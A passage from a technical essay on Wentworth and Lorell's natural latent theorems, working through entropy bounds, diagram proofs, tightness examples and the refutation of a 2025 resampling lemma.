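| Less I(X1;X2\|Λ,Λ′) | 0.009 |
| True value, I(Λ′;X\|Λ) | 0.060 |

In the diagram proof, the first two losses come from adding the arrow between Λ and Λ′, once in each diagram. The third is an unused term that the simple Frankenstein rule includes in the sum.

The true value, 0.0602 bits, is slightly above a single redundancy error, 0.0595 bits, so a bound of ε_med + ε_red would be false even for this simple example. B predicts Λ′ slightly less well than X1 does, because Λ′ differs from X1 exactly 1% of the time and from B 1.01% of the time.

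The difference between the two constants is easier to see when the mediator is poor. If we replace Alice's latent with a constant and keep the same observables and Λ′, the mediation error becomes the full mutual information between X1 and X2, 0.860 bits. The published bound is then 1.84 bits, which is useless because Λ′ has only one bit of entropy. The chain-rule bound is 0.979 bits, exactly the true value, so it is tight in the worst case.

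### The addendum of June 2024

The theorem allows two natural latents to contain different noise. The original post dealt with this by putting each latent into a standard form, which replaces every value of Λ with the distribution over X that it implies. Values that imply the same distribution merge, which removes noise such as an unrelated die roll. Wentworth and Lorell stated that natural latents in this form are approximately unique, but did not quantify the error.

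Standard form is unreliable when errors are small but not zero, because it removes only noise that is exactly independent of X. Suppose Alice appends a coin flip whose chance of heads changes by one in a million depending on X1. The flip adds almost nothing to any of the errors, but heads and tails now imply slightly different distributions over X, so the standard form keeps the whole bit. One of the pair later advised a reader in the comments to ignore standard form, since they had largely stopped using it.

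The addendum, dated 12 June 2024, instead assumes that X nearly determines each latent. It expresses this with the diagram Λ′←X→Λ′, in which the two copies of Λ′ are always equal. A variable is independent of its own copy given X only if X determines it, and the diagram's error is H(Λ′|X). Combining this diagram with the theorem's conclusion, Λ′→Λ→X, yields Λ′←Λ→Λ′, which means that Λ nearly determines Λ′.

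In terms of entropies, H(Λ′|Λ) exceeds I(Λ′;X|Λ) by H(Λ′|Λ,X), which is at most H(Λ′|X), as the first section noted. With a resampled latent and the chain-rule bound, this gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + r1 + r2 + H(Λ′|X).

The same argument with the latents swapped also bounds H(Λ|Λ′), so the two latents are approximately isomorphic, meaning each nearly determines the other.

For the noisy bit, H(Λ′|X) is 0.0213 bits, which raises the bound from 0.119 to 0.140. The true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is h(0.0101), or 0.081 bits. Swapping the latents gives the same two figures, because B and its resampled copy play symmetrical roles. A resampled latent is independent of Λ given X, so H(Λ′|Λ,X) equals H(Λ′|X) and the extra step adds no slack here. The whole gap of 0.059 bits between the bound and the true value comes from the bound on I(Λ′;X|Λ).

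The addendum's assumption and the deterministic conditions both fail for unrounded latents. If the latent is a coin's bias drawn to unlimited precision, H(Λ′|X) is infinite, so the new bound is vacuous, although the bound on I(Λ′;X|Λ) is still about 1 bit.

Wentworth and Lorell later built the assumption into the definition of redundancy, so their 2025 theorem requires no third condition or resampling. Its bound is ε_med + 2ε_red, with ε_red now measured by H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2), which gives 0.162 bits for the noisy bit. This is 0.021 bits more than the addendum's bound because it counts H(Λ′|X) a second time, so that the theorem holds however the two latents are related.

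## Why the error grows with the number of observables

The main theorem of the 2023 post covers any number of observables, X1 to Xn. Its conditions extend those of the two-observable theorem, with X₋ᵢ standing for all the observables except Xi:

- Λ makes all n observables independent of one another. The error ε_med is the KL divergence from P(Λ,X) to P(Λ) ∏ P(Xi|Λ).
- Leaving out any one observable loses little information about Λ′, which is weak redundancy. There are n errors, r_i = I(Λ′;Xi|X₋ᵢ), and ε_red is the largest of them.
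- X separates the two latents, with error I(Λ;Λ′|X).

The conclusion is again that Λ nearly separates Λ′ from X. Adding up the errors along the published proof gives

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ n(ε_med + ε_red + I(Λ;Λ′|X)).

At n = 2, this is the published bound from the previous section. At n = 1000, an error of 0.01 bits in any one of the three terms adds 10 bits to the bound. Wentworth and Lorell were unimpressed with their result because of this growth, which could be a weakness of the proof or a property of latents that are only weakly redundant.

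### One diagram per observable

The proof in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* builds one diagram for each of the n observables. For Xᵢ, it stitches the mediation diagram to a diagram in which Λ′ depends only on X₋ᵢ. It then adds an arrow from Λ to Λ′ and moves Λ′ to the top, as in the two-observable proof. In the resulting diagram, the only arrow into Xᵢ comes from Λ, while the other observables may also have arrows from Λ′.

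The Frankenstein rule then combines all n diagrams in one step, taking the arrows into Xi from the i-th diagram. In the combined diagram, no observable has an arrow from Λ′, which is what the proof needed to show. But each of the n diagrams was derived from the same mediation diagram, so each one's total error includes ε_med. The simple version of the rule adds these n totals, so it counts ε_med n times.

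The factor of n also appears when the proof doesn't use diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a commentary on Wentworth and Lorell's paper, proves the theorem using only identities between entropies. The proof bounds a term for one observable by a mediation error and a redundancy error, then sums over all n observables.

### Two measures of dependence

A more careful bound needs two quantities that generalize mutual information to n variables. Total correlation compares the cost of describing the variables separately with the cost of describing them together:

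TC(X) = Σ H(Xi) − H(X).

Dual total correlation starts from the joint entropy and subtracts the part of each variable that the others can't predict:

DTC(X) = H(X) − Σ H(Xi|X₋ᵢ).

For two variables, the total correlation and the dual total correlation both equal the mutual information, as *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (2018) notes. For more variables they can differ greatly, although each is zero only if all the variables are independent. *Dual Total Correlation*, a documentation page for the Python library dit, computes both for two small distributions. Three copies of one fair bit have a total correlation of 2 bits and a dual total correlation of 1 bit. Three bits that are random except for a fixed parity, meaning that the number of ones is always even or always odd, have a total correlation of 1 bit and a dual total correlation of 2 bits.

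The mediation error is the total correlation of the observables given Λ. But the dual total correlation is what appears when we expand the quantity in the theorem. Start from

I(Λ′;X|Λ) = H(X|Λ) − H(X|Λ,Λ′).

By the definition of dual total correlation, H(X|Λ) equals DTC(X|Λ) + Σ H(Xi|X₋ᵢ,Λ). The second entropy splits in the same way, and its dual total correlation can't be negative, so dropping it gives

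I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ DTC(X|Λ) + Σ I(Λ′;Xi|X₋ᵢ,Λ).

If X separates the latents exactly, the i-th term of the sum is at most r_i, by the same step as in the two-observable derivation.

What remains is to bound the dual total correlation by the total correlation. Adding the two definitions gives

TC(X) + DTC(X) = Σ I(Xi;X₋ᵢ).

Each of the n terms on the right is at most TC(X), because TC(X) = I(Xi;X₋ᵢ) + TC(X₋ᵢ). So DTC(X) ≤ (n−1)·TC(X). The same holds given Λ, and therefore

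I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ (n−1)·ε_med + Σ r_i.

If the separation is imperfect, the bound increases by n·I(Λ;Λ′|X). At n = 2, it reduces to the chain-rule bound from the previous section. Compared with the published bound, it counts the mediation error one fewer time and keeps the redundancy errors separate. For a thousand observables with similar errors, the improvement is tiny.

The factor n−1 is exact only if TC(X₋ᵢ) is zero for every i. That requires any n−1 of the observables to be mutually independent, even though all n together are not. Bits with a fixed parity have this property.

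### A parity example

The following example is a direct calculation, not a published result. A machine has n displays. With probability 1−p it is off, and every display shows an "off" symbol. With probability p it is on, and the displays show random bits, constrained so that the number of ones is even. Let Λ be the state of the on/off switch and Λ′ be X, the list of what all the displays show.

When the machine is off, the displays have no uncertainty left. When it is on, each display has an entropy of 1 bit, but together they have only n−1 bits, because the parity rule fixes the last one. The mediation error is therefore

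ε_med = p·(n − (n−1)) = p.

Every redundancy error is zero. If the other displays are off, so is the missing one, and if they show bits, their parity determines the missing bit. X also separates the latents exactly, because Λ′ is a function of X. But for someone who knows only that the machine is on, all n−1 bits are still unknown, so

I(Λ′;X|Λ) = H(X|Λ) = (n−1)p.

This equals the careful bound, so the factor n−1 is tight in the worst case for every n. With 1000 displays and p = 0.001, the only non-zero error is 0.001 bits, but the latents differ by 0.999 bits. The switch has an entropy of 0.011 bits, so Λ′ carries nearly ninety times as much information about X as Λ does.

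Both variables are natural latents by the weak definition. Anyone can read the switch from a single display, and X mediates between its own components perfectly. The switch matters because it lets us make the mediation error as small as we like. With p = 1 the same calculation works, but the mediation error is a full bit, and a theorem about small errors need not cover that case.

Weak redundancy allows this because it requires only that the other observables can make up for the loss of any one. A parity check likewise makes any one lost bit of a stored file recoverable, even though the file's contents are not common to all its bits.

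The sum of redundancy errors is also necessary. Suppose a thousand sensors fail independently, each with probability 1 in 10,000. Because the failures are independent, a constant Λ has no mediation error. Let Λ′ be the full list of which sensors have failed. Leaving out one sensor loses 0.0015 bits, but the full list contains 1.47 bits and the constant contains none. This difference is again exactly what the bound allows. Lowering either coefficient therefore requires stronger assumptions about the latents.

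### Two ways to remove n

Wentworth and Lorell's first remedy is to group the observables into two blocks, A and B, and apply the two-observable theorem to the blocks. The June 2024 addendum builds this into its notation by letting the redundancy condition refer to the subsets in a partition of X. The bound becomes

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ I(A;B|Λ) + I(Λ′;B|A) + I(Λ′;A|B),

again assuming that X separates the latents. The first term is never more than ε_med, because the total correlation of all the observables is I(A;B|Λ) plus the total correlations within the two blocks. So the mediation error now counts at most once. In return, each half of the data must nearly suffice for Λ′ without the other half.

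The other remedy is strong redundancy, under which any single observable nearly suffices. We can then choose any two observables, say X1 and X2, and treat the rest as the further variable Z that the two-observable theorem allows. This gives

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₋₁|X1) + I(Λ′;X₋₂|X2).

This error bound also doesn't depend on n, because the argument uses only two of the observables. This is why *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes strong redundancy across all of them as "way more than we need" for matching two agents' latents.

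Neither remedy makes the parity example go away. If we split the displays into two equal blocks, each block leaves n/2 − 1 bits of the other undetermined when the machine is on. The mediation error between the blocks is p, so the bound is

p + 2p(n/2 − 1) = (n−1)p,

the same as before. But now most of it comes from large redundancy errors, which make it plain that the contents of the displays are not common to the two halves.

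### What the remedies demand of the data

In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell call the direct bound for 1000 rolls of a die "quite poor" and expect that splitting the rolls into two blocks of 500 would give a much better one. Whether it does depends on which latent we compare with the bias.

The table gives the bounds, in bits, for three cases in which the mediation error is exactly zero. The observables in the first case are the resampling post's 24 noisy measurements of one quantity. In the second, they are the 1000 rolls of the die, with all biases equally likely beforehand. In both, Λ is the underlying quantity and Λ′ is a copy of it resampled given X. In the third, the observables are 1000 flips of a coin with a uniformly distributed bias, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ records whether more than 500 flips came up heads. The die figures and the coin's two-block and true values use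 a large-sample approximation.

| | 24 measurements | Bias of a die | Majority of coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every observable separately | 0.73 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Two equal blocks | 0.99 | 5.0 | 0.08 |
| Two single observables | 4.28 | 34 | 1.6 |
| True value of I(Λ′;X\|Λ) | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.04 |

For the die's bias, grouping makes the bound worse. A die has five free parameters, and doubling the data adds half a bit of information about each, so the two blocks of 500 rolls each have a redundancy error of 2.5 bits, for a total of 5 bits. The error for leaving out a single roll is (5/2)·log₂(1000/999), or 0.0036 bits, and a thousand of these add up to 3.6 bits. The single-roll total is smaller because each roll adds less information about the bias than the one before. The weak redundancy error measures what a roll adds after 999 others, when it adds least, while the block errors also include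 rolls that come after only 500 others. Both bounds are still useful, because the 1000 rolls give roughly 18 bits of information about the bias.

When the variable is the majority result of the coin flips, grouping the flips into two blocks lowers the bound by a factor of twelve. The direct bound is 1 bit, which is useless because a yes-or-no variable can't have more entropy than that. A single flip can change the result only in a very close vote, which happens about twice in a thousand runs. But in such a vote, reversing any one of about 500 flips would change the result, so the direct bound includes the same close vote about 500 times, while the two-block bound includes it only twice.

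Grouping the observables helps more when mediation is imperfect. The thousand rolls might be slightly dependent given the bias, perhaps because of how the thrower picks up the die. If the total mediation error is 0.01 bits, the direct bound grows by about 10 bits, and the two-block bound by at most 0.01. For the 24 measurements, the two-block bound is lower once the mediation error exceeds about 0.012 bits. The direct bound has to cover the case where the remaining dependence is parity-like, even if there is no reason to expect that of dice.

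Grouping works only if there is enough data for each block to determine the latent and the two agents agree on the blocks. They can choose any split, so they can look for the one with the smallest errors. Grouping doesn't help if the latent depends on information held in only one block.

Strong redundancy requires much more, as the third row of the table shows. Its bound for the die is about 34 bits, nearly twice the information that all the rolls together give about the bias, because a single roll gives only about half a bit. Strong redundancy suits cases like the thermometer in still water.

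A reader of the 2023 post raised an example from social science: women may be nicer than men on average, but meeting one woman and one man won't establish it. One of the post's two writers replied that weak redundancy fits such averages, since dropping one person from a big sample barely changes them. The strongest condition would require the latent to be recoverable from any one person, as with a generalization that has no exceptions. When that condition does hold, the errors are much smaller.

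Alice's translation problem doesn't require the strong condition either, since the argument in *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* yields only weak redundancy. Strong redundancy is an extra assumption about the world, and it became Wentworth and Lorell's usual one after 2023. Their September 2025 paper uses a deterministic form of it, so the bound no longer contains n. The paper still repeats the remark that the bound for the die scales with n, but under its own definition the problem is that no single roll comes close to determining the bias. Grouping the rolls into two blocks of 500 makes redundancy plausible, provided that the agents round the bias coarsely enough for 500 rolls to determine it.

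## The deterministic theorem and why its constant cannot be lowered

The June 2024 addendum assumed that X nearly determines each latent. Five weeks later, on 19 July, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* made a stronger assumption at the outset, that each observable by itself nearly determines Λ′. In this version the redundancy errors are entropies:

r1 = H(Λ′|X1) and r2 = H(Λ′|X2),

and ε_red is the larger of the two. The mediation error is still I(X1;X2|Λ). The theorem concludes that Λ nearly determines Λ′:

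H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + r1 + r2 ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

This is the main theorem of Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper. They call it "Mediator Determines Redund", where a redund is a redundant latent.

### Attaching a determined variable

The diagram proof depends on one new rule, the Dangly Bit Lemma. If X nearly determines Y and a diagram already includes X, the lemma lets a prover attach an extra copy of Y with a single arrow into it from X. This raises the error by at most H(Y|X).

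Let Z be all the other variables in the diagram. The new copy of Y has no arrows from Z, so Y is independent of Z given X under the new diagram. This adds I(Y;Z|X) to the error. Knowing Z can't remove more uncertainty about Y than remains given X, so the added error is at most H(Y|X).

The theorem takes two uses of the lemma:

1. Start with the mediation diagram, X1←Λ→X2, which has an error of ε_med.
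2. Attach a copy of Λ′ to X1, which adds at most H(Λ′|X1).
3. Attach another copy of Λ′ to X2, which adds at most H(Λ′|X2). The diagram is now Λ′←X1←Λ→X2→Λ′.
4. Drop X1 and X2, which leaves Λ′←Λ→Λ′.

The error of the last diagram is H(Λ′|Λ), as in the June 2024 addendum. The published proofs don't explain the step that drops X1 and X2 in detail, but it is easy to justify. Removing the same variables from two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. In the distribution that the longer diagram implies, the two copies of Λ′ are independent given Λ, and they remain so after X1 and X2 are removed. By the transfer rule, the real distribution therefore satisfies Λ′←Λ→Λ′ with no more error than the longer diagram had.

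The proof needs two observables because it needs a branch for each copy of Λ′. One observable is not enough, although a reader of the September 2025 post suggested it might be. Any variable trivially mediates a single observable, so Λ could be a constant, which determines nothing. With more than two observables, a prover can pick whichever pair gives the smallest total, so the number of observables doesn't appear in the bound.

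### Three lines of entropy algebra

The same bound follows without diagrams:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|X1,Λ) + H(Λ′|X2,Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

H(Λ′|X1,Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|X1)

H(Λ′|X2,Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|X2)

The last two lines hold because knowing Λ as well as an observable can only reduce uncertainty. Substituting them into the top line gives the theorem. The top line is easier to understand without Λ, when it becomes H(Z) ≤ H(Z|X) + H(Z|Y) + I(X;Y). If X and Y each determine Z, then the entropy of Z is at most the information X and Y share. If they determine it imperfectly, the entropy can exceed that limit by at most the sum of the uncertainties they each leave about Z.

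Information theorists have long used this inequality. *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality* (Matveev and Romashchenko, 2025) calls it "well-known" and lists it in an appendix, together with the version that conditions on a further variable. An appendix to *Spectral Conditions for the Ingleton Inequality* (Matveev and Romashchenko, 2026) contains the whole deterministic theorem, in different notation, as an intermediate step. Both papers study the Ingleton inequality, a relation between entropies that some sets of four random variables violate. The Ingleton inequality always holds when the information shared by X and Y is "extractable", which means that some W satisfies I(X;Y|W) = 0, H(W|X) = 0 and H(W|Y) = 0. These are the conditions for an exact deterministic natural latent.

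A computer can also check the inequality. It is a sum of basic inequalities about information, such as that conditional mutual information is never negative. Deciding whether such a sum exists is a linear programming problem, and Matveev and Romashchenko list several free programs that solve it. So there is little reason to doubt this theorem, even if one doubts the diagram rules. Wentworth and Lorell contributed the interpretation, in which the inequality relates the concepts of two agents.

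### What the change gained

The deterministic theorem has two conditions, and the 2023 theorem had three. The 2023 version also required I(Λ;Λ′|X) to be small, so that the latents were related only through the observables. In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell spent a section discussing which joint distribution this condition referred to, and called it "pesky".

Under the deterministic definition, Λ and Λ′ are automatically approximately independent given X, because I(Λ;Λ′|X) is at most H(Λ′|X), which is at most ε_red. The theorem therefore applies to the agents' actual latents without resampling.

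The three-coin counterexample from the 2023 comments shows the difference between stochastic and deterministic redundancy. Its mediation error and both stochastic redundancy errors are zero, although Λ′, which records whether Λ and X1 differ, is independent of Λ. But Λ′ is also independent of each observable alone, so each deterministic redundancy error is one bit. The bound on H(Λ′|Λ) is two bits and the true value is one, so the example does not contradict the deterministic theorem.

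The conclusion is also stronger, because Λ′ is now nearly an ordinary function of Λ. The 2023 theorem made Λ′ a stochastic function of Λ, so Λ′ could contain any amount of noise that Λ couldn't predict. In an introduction to the September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell called the earlier draft "mediocre", mainly because the stochastic conditions added a confusing caveat to every result.

### What it gave up

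The theorem is of little use for latents that contain much noise. Wentworth and Lorell switched to it when they believed they had proved that a stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one, so the switch would lose nothing. That proof had a fatal flaw. The 2024 post had already listed another drawback, the loss of "some theoretical tools", notably the resampling construction. A latent built by random draws usually contains noise that no single observable determines.

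Rounding removes noise, but it has a price of its own. Take a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and flip it in two batches of 1000. Neither batch determines the exact bias, so suppose that Alice rounds the bias to the nearest tenth and Bob rounds it down to a tenth. A large-sample calculation gives the errors:

- Alice's mediation error is about 0.88 bits, because both batches contain information about where the bias lies between her rounding points.
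- Each batch leaves about 0.31 bits of uncertainty about Bob's value.

The bound on H(Λ′|Λ) is therefore about 1.5 bits, for a latent with 3.3 bits of entropy. The true value is 0.9 bits, so more than half of the bound is a real difference between the two latents. For example, if Alice has 0.3, the bias is between 0.25 and 0.35, so Bob is equally likely to have 0.2 or 0.3.

Changing the grid doesn't help much, because a finer grid raises the redundancy errors and a coarser one raises the mediation error. The same calculation suggests that the bound never falls much below 1.5 bits, however long the batches are. Longer batches let Alice and Bob use a finer grid, so their latents carry more information while the error stays about the same.

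### The exact slack

Each of the three lines of algebra drops something that can't be negative. Putting those terms back turns the theorem into an equation. The formula is a direct calculation, not a result that Wentworth and Lorell state:

ε_med + r1 + r2 − H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ;Λ′|X1) + I(Λ;Λ′|X2) + H(Λ′|X1,X2,Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ′).

The first line of the proof drops the last two terms, which Matveev and Romashchenko identify for the version without Λ. The other lines drop one term each. Replacing r1 + r2 with 2ε_red adds further slack equal to the difference between the two redundancy errors.

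I(Λ;Λ′|X1) is the information that the mediator Λ provides about Λ′ beyond what X1 provides. The bound includes all the uncertainty that X1 leaves about Λ′, even though Λ may remove some of it. I(Λ;Λ′|X2) is the same quantity for X2. These terms are large when Λ predicts Λ′ better than the observables do, for example when Λ is the bias of a coin and the observables are short batches of flips.

H(Λ′|X1,X2,Λ) is the noise in Λ′, the uncertainty that remains when the observables and the mediator are all known. Both redundancy errors include it in full, so the bound counts it twice, although H(Λ′|Λ) includes it only once. If Bob appends a private die roll to his latent, the bound rises by 5.17 bits and H(Λ′|Λ) by 2.58.

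I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ′) is the dependence between the observables that neither latent explains. The mediation error includes all the dependence that Λ fails to explain, even if it has nothing to do with Λ′. Suppose two thermometers in the same room share a slight electrical fault, and neither Alice's latent nor Bob's records it. Alice's mediation error includes the dependence this causes, but omitting the fault doesn't make it any harder to determine Bob's latent from hers.

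The formula also shows where the diagram proof loses information. Attaching a copy of Λ′ to X2 adds exactly H(Λ′|X2) to the error, because the copy already attached to X1 determines the new one. For the copy attached to X1, the proof overstates the added error by the noise term. The other three losses occur when the proof drops the observables.

### A case with no slack

For the theorem to be tight, all four terms must be zero in the same distribution. A simple construction achieves this, again by direct calculation. Let A, B and C be independent variables, each with entropy δ, and set

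X1 = (C,A), X2 = (C,B), Λ = a constant, Λ′ = (A,B,C).

Since Λ is constant, the mediation error is everything that X1 and X2 share, which is C. Someone who knows X1 lacks only B, and someone who knows X2 lacks only A. All three errors are therefore δ, and the bound is 3δ. The constant gives no information about Λ′, so

H(Λ′|Λ) = H(A,B,C) = 3δ.

The bound holds with equality for every δ, however small.

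The example works just as well with an informative latent instead of a constant. Suppose two computers in one room both log the rounded room temperature. C indicates whether there was a power cut, which both logs show. A and B indicate whether the first and second computers crashed, and each crash appears only in that computer's own log. Each of these three events happens on one day in a thousand, independently of the others and of the temperature, so δ is 0.0114 bits.

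Alice's latent is the temperature alone, and Bob's is the temperature and all three events. Adding the temperature to both observables and both latents changes none of the errors, so H(Λ′|Λ) is still 3δ, or 0.034 bits. Alice's latent omits one event that the logs share, and Bob's includes two that they don't share. Each of these three errors adds its full amount to H(Λ′|Λ).

The three entropies don't have to be equal. If C, B and A have entropies c, b and a, then the mediation error is c, the redundancy errors are b and a, and H(Λ′|Λ) is c + b + a. These errors can be any three non-negative numbers, so no formula that uses only the errors, linear or not, can give an upper bound smaller than their sum that always holds. Raising the coefficients of two errors doesn't allow a smaller coefficient for the third, because the two corresponding entropies can be zero.

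Alice's and Bob's latents in the computer example both satisfy the natural latent conditions to within δ. Alice's has no redundancy error, and Bob's has no mediation error. Bob's latent determines Alice's exactly, so the only uncertainty is about Bob's latent given Alice's. This might suggest a tighter bound on the two directions together than the 6δ from applying the theorem twice.

H(Λ′|Λ) and H(Λ|Λ′) can both equal 3δ in the same example, for a total of 6δ. The example adds a second room with an independent copy of the whole arrangement, and each of the two observables combines one log from each room. Alice records the three events only in the second room, and Bob records them only in the first. Each latent has a mediation error of δ from the power cut it omits and two redundancy errors of δ each from the crashes it includes.

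The average of H(Λ′|Λ) and H(Λ|Λ′) is a distance between variables, and Matveev and Romashchenko point out that it obeys the triangle inequality. Two deterministic natural latents over the same observables are at most 3ε apart in this distance if all their errors are at most ε. The two-room example contains a pair exactly 3ε apart.

A smaller constant therefore requires an extra assumption. For instance, if Λ′ is an exact function of X1, then r1 is zero and the bound falls to ε_med + ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example satisfies this assumption.

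### The coin and its majority

Wentworth and Lorell use the first section's coin example in their 2023 post, their March 2025 draft and their September 2025 paper. The coin is flipped in two batches of 1000. Λ is the coin's bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which is the side that came up more often.

Both ε_med and r1 are zero, as before. To find r2, the paper computes the probability of each number of heads in the first batch given the number in the second. Each batch has 1001 possible counts, few enough for a short Python script to sum over all the combinations. The result is H(Λ′|X2) = 0.058 bits.

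A rough check gives nearly the same number. The second batch leaves much doubt about the median only if the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, and the probability that the bias is that close to one half is about 0.06. In that case about one bit of uncertainty about the median remains, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The paper's stated bound of about 0.12 bits includes this error twice. Wentworth and Lorell leave the one-line correction as an exercise. Step 2 of the diagram proof adds r1 and step 3 adds r2, so the total is 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits.

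The true value takes a little more work. Given the bias θ, the share of heads in the first batch is approximately normal, with mean θ and a standard deviation near one half of 1/(2√1000), or 0.0158. The chance that heads are in the majority is therefore about Φ((θ − ½)/0.0158), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging the entropy of that outcome over all values of θ gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≈ 0.0158 × ∫ h(Φ(u)) du ≈ 0.0158 × 2.61 ≈ 0.041 bits,

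where h(p) is again the entropy of an event with probability p.

The remaining gap is 0.017 bits, and all of it comes from I(Λ;Λ′|X2). The second batch gives only an estimate of the bias, so also knowing the bias itself would improve a prediction of the first median. The other three slack terms are zero. Two are zero because Λ′ is a function of X1, so it has no noise and the mediator adds no information about it once X1 is known. The third is zero because the batches are independent given the bias, and remain independent when the first median is also known.

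A prediction from the second batch has random variation from both batches, while a prediction from the bias has variation from only one. This doubles the variance, so H(Λ′|X2) is √2 times H(Λ′|Λ). The ratio stays the same for longer batches. With a hundred times as many flips, both values fall by a factor of ten, and the bound is still about 41% too high.

The table applies the slack formula to this example, to the computer logs, and to the noisy bit from the 2023 theorem, where two copies of a fair bit are each wrong 1% of the time. All figures are in bits, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

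| | Noisy bit | Coin majority | Computer logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, ε_med + r1 + r2 | 0.162 | 0.058 | 0.034 |
| Less I(Λ;Λ′\|X1) | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| Less I(Λ;Λ′\|X2) | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Less H(Λ′\|X1,X2,Λ) | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |
| Less I(X1;X2\|Λ,Λ′) | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| True value, H(Λ′\|Λ) | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.034 |

A probability of error is easier to picture than a fraction of a bit, and more useful. A small conditional entropy does imply that some function gives the right value with high probability, a question that a footnote in the 2024 post leaves open. By a standard inequality, the best guess at a variable is wrong with a probability of at most half its conditional entropy in bits. The 0.058-bit bound therefore guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias can guess the median with at most a 2.9% chance of error. The actual chance is about 1.3%.

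The converse fails, because a variable that is zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random 1000-bit string is easy to guess but has an entropy of about 10 bits. The theorem's conclusion is therefore stronger than a guarantee that Alice and Bob will usually agree.

For the coin, the theorem applies in only one direction. The bias nearly determines the median but is far from being determined by it. The median is a redundant latent but a poor mediator, because it doesn't indicate how far the bias is from one half. Conditioning on it leaves about 2.9 bits of dependence between the batches.

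### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so the theorem applies to it in two ways. Suppose Λ is natural, with errors ε_med, r1 and r2.

If M is any other mediator, with mediation error m, then Λ takes the part of the redundant latent:

H(Λ|M) ≤ m + r1 + r2.

Every mediator nearly determines Λ, so Λ is approximately the smallest mediator, a property Wentworth and Lorell call minimality. The bound doesn't include Λ's own mediation error.

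If R is any other redundant latent, with redundancy errors s1 and s2, then Λ takes the part of the mediator:

H(R|Λ) ≤ ε_med + s1 + s2.

Λ nearly determines every redundant latent, so it is approximately the largest of them. This property is called maximality, and its error bound doesn't include the redundancy errors of Λ.

Each statement also bounds an entropy. A mediator's entropy is at most m + r1 + r2 below that of Λ, and a redundant latent's entropy is at most ε_med + s1 + s2 above it. Together, the two statements imply that two natural latents are approximately isomorphic.

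Alice needs her latent to be minimal for translation. It must satisfy the redundancy conditions because, as explained in the first section, Bob might use X1 or X2 itself as his latent. Mediation is a separate requirement because every mediator determines a constant, so a constant latent is minimal even when it isn't a mediator.

By the same argument, when Bob's mediator is exact, the theorem's bound is at most twice the best guarantee Alice can make. The theorem gives H(Λ|M) ≤ r1 + r2. Bob might use the less informative of the two observables as his mediator, which makes H(Λ|M) exactly ε_red, so the best guarantee lies between ε_red and r1 + r2.

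Both ends of that range occur. In the computer example, suppose Bob's latent is the temperature and the power cuts, which together form an exact mediator, and Alice's latent also includes the crashes. The uncertainty about her latent is then 2δ, the full r1 + r2. For the coin's majority result, r1 is zero, so the two ends of the range are equal. The 0.017 bits of slack appear only because Λ was the coin's bias. If Bob's latent is instead the second batch of flips, he has exactly 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, and the bound has no slack.

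## The 2025 resampling bound and its refutation

Stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in data, while deterministic ones have the stronger uniqueness theorem. Hoping to combine these advantages, Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists over the same observables, with errors larger by at most a constant factor. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and in August they published their own in two posts a day apart. Their overall factor of 9 came entirely from a lemma about resampling in the first post. That lemma is false, and it would still be false with any larger constant.

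### Redrawing a latent from one observable

The resampling in the 2023 theorem redraws a latent given all the observables, which leaves its joint distribution with them unchanged. In the new lemma, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, redraw it given X2 alone:

P(Λ̃ = λ | X1, X2) = P(Λ = λ | X2).

Someone who has seen only X2 can make this draw, so X1 adds nothing about Λ̃ once X2 is known, and I(Λ̃;X1|X2) is exactly zero. That leaves the other redundancy error, I(Λ̃;X2|X1). If Λ contains only information that both observables share, a draw based on X2 should behave much like the original, and this error should stay small. With r1 = I(Λ;X2|X1) and r2 = I(Λ;X1|X2), the lemma was

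I(Λ̃;X2|X1) ≤ 9·max(r1, r2),

for any distribution in which every combination of X1, X2 and Λ is possible.

The proof has three steps, with ε as the larger of r1 and r2:

1. Shrink the errors. Let Γ equal Λ with probability p, and otherwise take a constant value that Λ never takes. Every error for Γ is exactly p times the error for Λ, both before and after the redraw. If some distribution breaks the bound, another one therefore breaks it by the same ratio with errors as small as we like, so it is enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
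2. Replace the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q that are close together, the divergence in nats (units of about 1.44 bits) is roughly 2Σ(√P − √Q)². The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which treats the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates and measures the straight-line distance between the two points.
3. Use the triangle inequality. The proof goes from P(Λ|X2) to P(Λ|X), then to P(Λ|X1), and finally to P(Λ̃|X1). By assumption, the first two hops are at most √(ε/2) on average. The last hop compares two averages over X2 of distributions that are already that close, and averaging can't push them further apart. The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2), and doubling its square gives 9ε.

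Wentworth and Lorell also searched numerically for the worst case. The new error was at most about four times the sum of the two old ones, which would allow a constant of 8. But in the worst cases one old error was five to ten times the other, so they expected the true constant to be about 4. When they added the mediation error to the sum, the ratio fell to roughly 1.

### From the lemma to a deterministic latent

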